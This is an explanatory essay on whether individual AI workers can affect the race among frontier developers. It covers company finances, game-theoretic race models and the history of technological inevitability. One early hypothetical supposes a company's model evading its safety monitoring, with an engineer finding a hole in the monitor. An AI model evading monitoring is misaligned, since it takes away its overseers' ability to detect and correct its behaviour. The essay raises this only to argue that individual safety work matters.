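# Whether individuals can resist the race to build AI, and what their career choices change

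## What the futility claim says

The futility claim is that competition fixes the course of AI, so one person's refusal or career choice changes nothing that matters. Many people who work in the AI industry, or could, have come to this conclusion. The competition they have in mind is the AI race, in which each developer fears losing something important if a rival gets a more capable system first. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in such a race, and so are the governments of the United States and China. The best-known frontier companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The futility claim comes up when people weigh a job offer from one of these companies or wonder whether to quit one.

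In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote on X in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. He said they carry on partly for money and partly because they fear that "less responsible" competitors might misuse the technology or build it with less care. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. TheWrap (2026) reported that Coxon had asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

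Racing out of fear and racing for revenue would need different remedies. A company that fears a careless rival could stop racing if the rival became careful, or if both signed an agreement they trusted. Neither change would take away a company's reason to race if it is racing for revenue.

Marks himself rejects at least part of the futility claim. In the same post he wrote that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down", and that he does safety research because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. So he thinks that competition drives the companies and that his own job may still make a difference. The two views are consistent, though he has an obvious interest in believing that his job matters.

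### Three claims in one

People who say that resistance is futile usually run three claims together:

1. Competition fixes what gets built, and roughly when.
2. One worker's choice makes no difference.
3. One may therefore as well join.

The futility claim is that competition determines what gets built. It is about companies and states, not individual workers. *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, by the pseudonymous forum writer A. Nobody, gives one of the strongest versions. The essay argues that if one company keeps its safety limits, another will drop them, and the reckless firms will win the customers because safeguards cost money and reduce performance. In its account, if one government slows the work, another will speed up, and even a worldwide ban would fail because governments would continue in secret. The founders of the start-up Mechanize have argued for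 a similar conclusion from the history of technology.

Company executives hold a weaker version of the claim. Anthropic wrote in its safety policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Both statements concern unilateral restraint, which means holding back without a promise that rivals will do the same. Anthropic has been more favorable to joint restraint, writing in June 2026 that a general slowdown would probably be good if developers in the United States and China stopped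 together under verifiable rules, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigant ber om KI-pause*.

The executives describe a collective action problem, in which everyone would prefer joint restraint but each would do worse by holding back alone. Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, compares it to an arms race in which no one wants to ease up first. If that is right, competition fixes the course of AI only as long as no one arranges a joint stop. A. Nobody thinks no one ever will. Much of the argument about futility depends on whether someone will, which is a question about diplomacy and law more than about AI.

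People can also disagree about what "roughly" means. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the leading company shut down tomorrow and everyone else carried on at the same speed, its next advance would be delayed by about the length of its lead, which is a few months, or by longer if the followers had been copying it. Someone who wants the technology never to exist will consider that delay negligible, but Amodei, in the same essay, called a six-week delay to his own company's next model "very substantial".

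The claim that one worker's choice makes no difference can be false even if competition determines what gets built and when. A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if the person acts and what would have happened otherwise, and the futility claim requires that impact to be nil in every respect that matters. An engineer might work at one of three companies, all of which will reach some dangerous capability in 2028 whatever she does. She finds a hole in the system that monitors her company's model, and the person who would otherwise have had her job would have missed it. Her discovery doesn't change the date, but it may well change whether the model evades its monitoring in 2028.

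Amodei makes a similar argument about companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes him as writing that where many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". Amodei also says that job candidates can influence companies. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei runs Anthropic, and the story makes it look good. Mowshowitz raises another concern, that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise the practice whether or not it swayed them. But if the story is even partly true, a few people changed how rival companies behave while the race went on as before.

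A small effect can still matter. Cutting the chance that eight billion people die by one in a million would save eight thousand lives on average, and work that raises the chance by that much would cause eight thousand deaths on average. Governments might also be able to halt the race by treaty even if one recruiter's resignation changed nothing, so the claim that an individual can't affect the race doesn't imply that nobody can stop it.

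"One may as well join" doesn't follow from either claim, or from both together. If competition determines everything and a given worker makes no difference, it follows only that her joining won't make the outcome worse. Concluding that joining is fine also requires a moral premise, something like the idea that nobody does wrong by taking part in a harm that would have happened without them. The replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will", relies on this premise, which many people reject in ordinary life. For example, someone who buys a stolen bicycle can't defend the purchase by saying that another buyer was waiting.

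The inference also depends on how much good the person's other options would do. If joining changes nothing and another job would do a little good, then even someone who cares only about results should take the other job.

AI companies tend to offer a similar-sounding argument that works differently. Anthropic has written that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others; the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes the passage, unimpressed. This argument shares the premise that competition determines what gets built, but it also depends on the premise that who builds it matters a great deal. Someone who accepts it therefore can't also hold that nobody's choices make a difference, at least where companies are concerned. The argument also needs a moral premise. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up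 to its ideals*, asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can build it more safely than the competition, and whether billions of dollars in pay change the answer. So8res admits to having no confident answer, but insists that anyone who takes on that task has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to force it.

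### Who the one worker is

The race depends on many AI-adjacent workers besides the researchers people tend to picture when they hear "one worker". They include engineers, product and sales staff, recruiters, policy staff, and the people who make the chips and build and run the data centres.

Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. Safety work is work whose main aim is to reduce the harm AI systems could do. Because the first is defined by its effect and the second by its aim, a project can be both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents and also make the model more useful and easier to sell. People also move between the two kinds of work. While Anthropic held back its next model in late 2026, it transferred dozens of engineers from capabilities work to teams for safety, monitoring, safeguards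 and compliance, and more than a hundred other employees were to follow, according to Amodei's account in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Many jobs fit neither term neatly. Sales staff don't train models, but they bring in the money that pays for the next one. Recruiters affect who gets hired for the other jobs. Policy staff argue for or against rules that would bind all the companies at once. If A. Nobody is right, their work is pointless, but it is unusually important if the race is a collective action problem. A technician at a chip factory may supply several rivals, so her work speeds up the field without favouring any of them. It would be odd if "your choice makes no difference" were equally true of all these people.

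### Two meanings of "futile"

So far "futile" has described resistance. It can also describe racing itself, on the grounds that the winner gains nothing lasting, but that is a separate claim with different evidence.

The evidence for it is decent as far as ordinary business goes. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024.

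Both kinds of futility can be real at once. A shopkeeper who opens on Sundays because the shop across the road does may gain no customers by opening but lose some by closing. The two kinds have opposite implications for what to do. If resistance is hopeless, bargaining for a halt is pointless, but if the prize is worth little, everyone gives up little by agreeing to stop, so a deal should be easier to reach.

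The racers' best reply is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, could make the next lead different. If each model speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing as earlier leads did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic as telling investors that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Falling prices are weak evidence against a widening lead, since no developer has yet had an AI build its successor without people.

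### How market pressure reaches a developer

An AI company has to commit to much of its spending on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run its models, before it knows how well the resulting model will do. Investors fund this spending because they expect revenue, which depends on customers preferring the company's model to its competitors' models.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company had also committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing power and the facilities that house it, with $69.8 billion due within a year. At the third quarter's rate, the total equals about thirteen years of revenue, and the amount due within a year is slightly more than one year's revenue. NDTV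 Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that customers mostly pay according to use, while many of the infrastructure costs are fixed. If growth disappoints, income drops while most of the bills stay the same.

These sums count against A. Nobody's argument that AI development "can happen in a basement with enough computing power". Few organisations can spend this much, which should make a joint stop easier to police than A. Nobody allows.

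More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's sales in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Customers move to the newest model when there is one, but many would presumably have stayed with the old one if nobody had released anything better. The income Anthropic would lose from a six-month pause therefore depends on whether rivals pause too, and can't be inferred from the sales figure alone.

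Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. If Anthropic slowed down, two of its big shareholders would have their own products ready for its customers.

A company that paused alone might also lose some of its best people to a competitor before it wanted to resume. Anthropic named the loss of key staff among the risks to its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But Amodei's story about job candidates suggests that caution also attracts some people.

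The stock market is another source of pressure. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. Public shareholders want growth, but their power to demand it varies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Its seven co-founders also control 50.1 per cent of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so outside shareholders can't force the company to go faster by voting. But they can sell, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise capital and reduces the value of employees' shares.

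On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", in a message that appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company has enough money to keep that promise for a while. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, which could cover the next year's compute bill. For now, Anthropic is under pressure to keep growing but is not close to bankruptcy.

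Governments also add to the pressure. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the contest with China that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", TheWrap reported. A developer whose government takes that view can expect little credit for slowing down. Governments are also customers. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company is fighting the designation in court (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The dispute was about how the government may use the models, not how fast companies build them, but it shows a state punishing a developer for refusing its demands.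 Even so, Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of the year.

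## What models of a race say about holding back alone

Customers, investors and governments all put a developer at a disadvantage if it holds back alone. The size of that disadvantage depends on how its rivals respond. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices, whose results depend on what others choose. The simplest useful model has two developers, A and B, each of which either races or holds back.

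### One game with two sets of payoffs

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assign payoffs to this game. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Their first table represents the view of people who want their own country to race. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
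|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and B should reason the same way. They both end up with 2 when they could both have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise from B to hold back doesn't solve it, because even if B keeps the promise, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3.

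A legal penalty for racing would solve this problem. If the penalty is 1.5, a developer that races alone gets 2.5, less than the 3 it gets if both hold back, so each will hold back if it expects the other to. If the penalty is above 2, each does best by holding back, whatever the other does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the first table is wrong even without a penalty, and they change three of its numbers. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt the winner could dominate everyone else. They raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the risks of AI and war.

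| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by holding back if B does, but should still race if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but may each run off after a hare. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both developers race and one where both hold back. In each, neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

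The first game becomes the second when holding back together has a higher payoff than racing alone. As long as racing alone has the higher payoff, each developer will race even if it trusts the other to hold back. Making the mutual race worse doesn't change this by itself. If the payoff when both race drops from 2 to 1 and nothing else changes, racing is still the best choice whatever the rival does. So a developer can sincerely believe that the race is terrible for everyone and still be better off racing.

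If we take the numbers at face value, no amount of trust in B is enough to justify A holding back in the first game. In the second, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above one in three. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that the dangers of a race to superintelligence make it a stag hunt (or "trust dilemma"), in which cooperation is strategically sound.

These payoffs are judgements, so someone who thinks the winner will rule the world would put back the 4, or probably a higher number. In both tables, holding back against a rival that is certain to race gets you nothing. Even that could be wrong if the danger is extreme enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that human extinction may be much worse than an adversary's victory, and a developer that believed this might rather lose a race than make it more dangerous by joining.

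### Racing to the Precipice

Real developers choose how careful to be, not just whether to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model around that choice. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
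4. With probability s the winner's AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

The number e measures a team's enmity toward its rivals. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution makes up for the whole gap in skill between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

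Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the added risk in those wins lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) is above 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − s.

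Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity, μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
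| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when the technology rewards skill over risk-taking. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own strength. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins.

Surprisingly, more knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risks with safety. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader always wins, but it sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so it takes less care when a rival is close. The paper recommends building trust and merging teams. It recommends secrecy more hesitantly, because secrecy can get in the way of trust.

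Armstrong and colleagues don't work out what happens when one team holds back alone, but their assumptions are enough to calculate it. In the first row, two teams that know nothing each choose a safety level of one half. If one switches to full precautions and the other doesn't react, the careful team's chance of winning falls from one in two to one in eight, and its expected payoff halves. The chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to 44.

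Now suppose the careful team can publicly commit to staying careful, and the rival believes it. The rival then faces less of a threat, so its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster drops to about 12 per cent. The careful team wins a third of the time, always safely, and its expected payoff is 0.33, compared with 0.25 in the original race.

That result depends heavily on there being only one rival. With five teams, a team that commits to full precautions has almost no chance of winning, the other four keep competing with each other, and the risk falls only from 80 per cent to about 75 per cent. The frontier has more than two companies, so the five-team case probably describes them better. The result also depends on the rival fearing a disaster, which is an assumption of the model.

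### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) what could get companies out of such a race. They define cooperation as keeping up a decent level of investment in safety, security and the study of social effects. Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else.

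They start from the table of payoffs and look for whatever makes cooperation a better bet. They find five factors:

- High trust: each company thinks the other is likely to cooperate.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting a rival's cooperation.
- Shared downside: both lose a lot if neither cooperates.

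The less a company loses by being left behind, the less it needs to trust its rival before holding back. In the stag hunt above, holding back was A's better choice only if A thought B had more than a one in three chance of holding back. If being left behind has a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold falls to one in five. A company that visibly trusts its rival also gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and suspicion is returned in the same way.

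Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also want to reach the market first, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. These forces are weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, but nothing about the technology means they must stay weak. They also point to industry self-regulation, which has worked better in American nuclear power than in chemicals, perhaps because a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme and can punish offenders.

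Companies also compete over many rounds, which usually makes cooperation easier than in a single round because each can reward or punish what the others did last time. Cooperation is harder if AI advances so fast that one round settles everything.

### How much danger it takes

Several models from 2025 and 2026 let the level of danger vary, and their conclusions about holding back alone change with it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe round moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. At the end, a company that took risks may lose everything it earned, including the prize.

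*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the payoffs for two companies that each choose safe or unsafe development and never switch. If both are safe, each gets 59. If both are unsafe, each gets 68, provided they escape the penalty. If only one is unsafe, it gets 121.6, again provided it escapes the penalty, and the safe one gets 5.4.

The kind of game the two companies face now depends only on the chance that an always-unsafe company loses everything. Below about 13 per cent, both companies are better off if both are unsafe. From there to 51.5 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent it is a stag hunt, and above that, safety is each company's best choice whatever its rival does.

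The thresholds are high, and they come from a game in which a company that plays safe faces no penalty, because each company bears only its own risk. In reality, holding back from building a dangerous AI would not protect a company if a rival's system killed everyone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to advance, from a full stop to top speed. Safety knowledge improves at its own steady rate, which is slower than the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of what is known to be safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

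They call it pacing when the leader waits for safety to catch up, and they find three regions:

- When the risk is low, permanent joint pacing is impossible, because either firm would gain by breaking away.
- When the risk is moderate, both racing and pacing are stable, so what the firms expect of each other decides which they get.
- When the risk is high, pacing is stable and permanent all-out racing isn't, since a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

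The boundaries depend on α, the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability; β, the rate at which they shrink with its rival's; and g, the speed of safety progress as a share of top development speed. Pacing becomes possible when the risk reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being stable when the risk exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, in units that have no real-world counterpart.

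Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with a risk of 0.9. If a leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Holding back alone leaves the leader worse off, consistent with the futility claim, but by only 1.5 per cent. If the rival responds by pacing, both firms stay safe and do better than in a race.

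In this model, pacing is easier to sustain when firms are more patient or safety progress is faster. Safety researchers could therefore help firms hold back as well as make their systems safer. But the firms in the model can't choose how much safety research to do, so we can't use it to estimate how large that effect is. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits. A firm that cared about the victims would pace at lower levels of risk.

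Fudenberg and Koh come to nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy from Armstrong and colleagues. If firms can hide their latest systems, a cheat can build a lead before its rival notices, and at moderate risk a long enough delay in detection makes pacing unsustainable. The two results are compatible. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once, so it can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when they see a rival speed up, which gives each firm a reason not to cheat. I expect their model to be the better guide for companies that are trying to agree on a slowdown.

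The size of the prize matters as well as the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, each of which gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W plays the same role as enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A country that races lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85 to improve its odds of winning. The odds improve less when the technology is more unpredictable. For two evenly matched countries, racing against a rival that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50 per cent to 82 per cent when the model's uncertainty term is 0.1, but only to 54 per cent when it is 1.

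### Rivals who want to race

All of this assumes that the developers would like to slow down if the others did. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks many of them wouldn't. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejects the idea that AI is a coordination problem, because too many of the players don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He says they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

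In terms of the tables, Karnofsky changes B's payoffs and leaves A's alone. Suppose B gets 3 when both race and 2 when both hold back. Although A's payoffs may still be those of a stag hunt, B will race even if it trusts A completely.

If Karnofsky is right, a worker who leaves can't count on others following. Some people refuse to join the race because they think they should act as they would want everyone in their position to act. Karnofsky accepts that principle for littering but thinks it fails here, because the people who would have to follow the example don't reason the same way. If everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that development would slow slightly and less careful people would be in charge of it, which he thinks would be bad on balance.

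This is a weaker conclusion than the futility claim. Karnofsky grants that AI would slow down if all those people withdrew, and he would like it to. His view implies that rules binding those who won't hold back voluntarily are worth more than the example set by those who do, and he sees no way to get the risk really low without government policy.

Karnofsky acknowledges that he has a stake in the matter, since he is married to Anthropic's president and the couple's wealth depends heavily on the company. His evidence is mostly his own sense of what people in the industry say in private, which outsiders can't check. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the leaders of rival companies might be more worried than they let on. Karnofsky replied that he would be astonished if that were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China.

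Fourteen months later, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among the AI leaders who voiced support for Amodei's call to pace the frontier, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Leaders give up nothing by supporting a slowdown until they have to slow down, so their support doesn't refute Karnofsky. But it does make his picture of the industry look less certain than it did in 2025.

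Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes rivals race too, by convincing them both that they will be dominated if they don't and that joint restraint is hopeless. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investments supported the claim that it was racing to AGI. If that is right, an American race against China could cause China to start racing. Askell and colleagues give a similar warning about adversarial rhetoric.

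This reply applies to rivals who race out of fear, but much less to executives who think the danger is imaginary. It also does little about those who would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for a one-in-ten chance of building the most successful business in history, as Karnofsky suspects some would. The industry probably contains both fearful rivals and executives like these, in which case their proportions matter more than whether "coordination problem" is the right term.

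### Is there anything to win?

Developing a technology is only a race if there is a prize for coming first. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5, argues that nobody won such a prize for electricity. Edison got rich, but his descendants don't dominate the world, and every developed country has electricity. The same is true of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has an atom bomb or doesn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where the country that comes second has a somewhat worse plane.

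His exception is a fast takeoff, in which recursive self-improvement makes a six-month lead unbeatable overnight. But he thinks nobody could control the AI in that case. So anyone who thinks losing the race would be final should also be terrified of winning it carelessly, and people who say that AI is a normal technology have no reason to fear losing. He accepts one honest reason to race, which is that it would be good for someone who knew how to make such a system safe to get there first.

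Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a leader may need to be far ahead to dominate anyone, because rivals can steal its model, copy it by training on its answers, or sabotage the data centre. The short leads AI companies have had so far are consistent with this, though they don't rule out a takeoff.

Askell and colleagues point out that AI may be a perpetual race, with no finish line and a reward for whoever is ahead at the moment. Anthropic's dependence on sales of its newest models seems to fit this description. A company in such a race always has a reason to hurry, but it can recover from falling behind, so it risks less by holding back alone than it would in a race with a finish line.

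Weaker rivalry can even make joint restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with constant risk, cutting β from 1 to 0.2 in the example above raises the danger needed for pacing from 0.5 to 0.9. Firms that barely hurt each other have less to gain from stopping together, and they still want the revenue from better AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) formally splits the incentive to race into impatience, the danger a racer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize, and removing the prize addresses only the contest.

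### Companies without employees

None of these models can show which game the real companies are playing, because that depends on the chance of disaster, the value of a lead and the intentions of rivals, and nobody has measured any of them well. Many of the models also simplify the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players and takes the speed of safety learning as given, and acknowledges both as limitations.

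For someone deciding about a job, the bigger gap is that the models treat each company or country as a single agent with a single set of preferences. In *Racing to the Precipice* a team picks its safety level, but in a real company that level results from thousands of decisions by engineers, managers and executives who may want different things. An engineer might not care which company wins, which makes her enmity 0 and her ideal safety level 1, while her chief executive's enmity is close to 1. The model doesn't cover what happens when they disagree.

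Askell and colleagues treat companies as driven only by profit in order to study a bad case, but they don't find this plausible, since companies consist of people who care what their products do. They also warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. An employee who assumes her company can only maximise profit has little reason to object when it does.

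## What the history of technology shows about inevitability

The historical record offers some evidence, which the models don't, about whether real societies ever give up a profitable technology. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, think the record counts heavily against restraint. Their essay *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

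### The argument for a fixed course

Their argument has six steps:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so they come in a certain order. Nobody could build a telescope before people could grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon makes the invention.
3. Societies with similar problems arrive at similar tools, because there is often only one efficient solution.
4. If a technology offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage and has no close substitute, efforts to prevent it fail.
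5. AI that can fully replace workers offers such an advantage.
6. So people will build it, and anyone who hesitates can only choose between speeding it up and waiting for others to do it.

The second step relies on inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought this was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues extend the pattern to AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in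 2022.

Their third step uses the example of Mexico. When Hernán Cortés arrived there in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than ten thousand years. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

Nuclear weapons are the main evidence for the fourth step, since many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Barnett and colleagues add Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They discount the example of nuclear power because coal, gas and dams can do the same job for nearly the same price. They think nothing can substitute for full automation in that way, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still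 has to be in the room, while a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

In a 2015 paper, the political scientist Allan Dafoe worked out a more careful version of technological determinism. He calls its mechanism military-economic adaptationism, and it doesn't depend on what inventors want. States and companies compete, and some technologies make them richer or stronger. Competitors without those technologies lose ground, disappear or copy their rivals. Over time, the technologies that help groups win spread, even if most people dislike living with them.

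Dafoe also limits the claim by scale. Determinism looks more plausible across many societies over a long period than in one country over a few years, where people's choices shape technology a great deal. The mechanism should also weaken when competition does. Japan's rulers confined gun-making to a few licensed workshops during more than two centuries of peace, and Japanese firearms barely improved. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan soon began buying modern weapons.

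Selection of this kind is a good reason to expect useful technologies to spread eventually. It is much weaker evidence about what happens within ten or twenty years, the period most people deciding about an AI job care about. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer strengthen armies broadly but after a delay, partly by raising productivity elsewhere in the economy. If AI follows that pattern, a country that holds back for two years won't suffer the quick, overwhelming disadvantage that the fourth step requires, though recursive self-improvement could break the pattern.

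### What simultaneous invention leaves open

The telephone supports the futility claim about as well as any invention could. If Bell had given up in January 1876, Gray would probably have supplied much the same device soon afterwards. But pairs like Bell and Gray only show what happens when one of two inventors drops out. They are little evidence of what would happen if both did, or if most of the people able to do the work refused. They also come from fields where several people were already working on the same problem, so they are a biased sample of inventions.

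Penicillin is harder for determinists to explain. Grace (2022) notes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to develop it as a drug until 1939. Around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses in 1930. Penicillin was hard to purify, but the Oxford team that eventually managed it grew the mould in vessels modelled on bedpans, which weakens the argument that the prerequisites had been missing. An earlier team with the same determination might have saved a great many people.

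Independent inventions converge even less closely in date. Mesoamericans developed writing more than two thousand years after Mesopotamians did. Sometimes societies don't converge at all. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, a company building AI meant to keep people economically useful, gives an example in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to Mechanize. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians blame a lack of draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas. The llama argument is weak because the Andes are so steep, but the wheelbarrow argument is fair.

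The form an invention takes may not be inevitable, even if the invention itself is. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades ago.

Safeguards can arrive much later than the technology they make safer. Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler built petrol-driven vehicles independently in the mid-1880s, so someone would surely have invented the car without either of them. The three-point seat belt came more than seventy years later, when Nils Bohlin designed it for Volvo and the company let its competitors use the patent. Someone who pushed for seat belts in 1920 could have saved many lives, even though cars would have existed either way.

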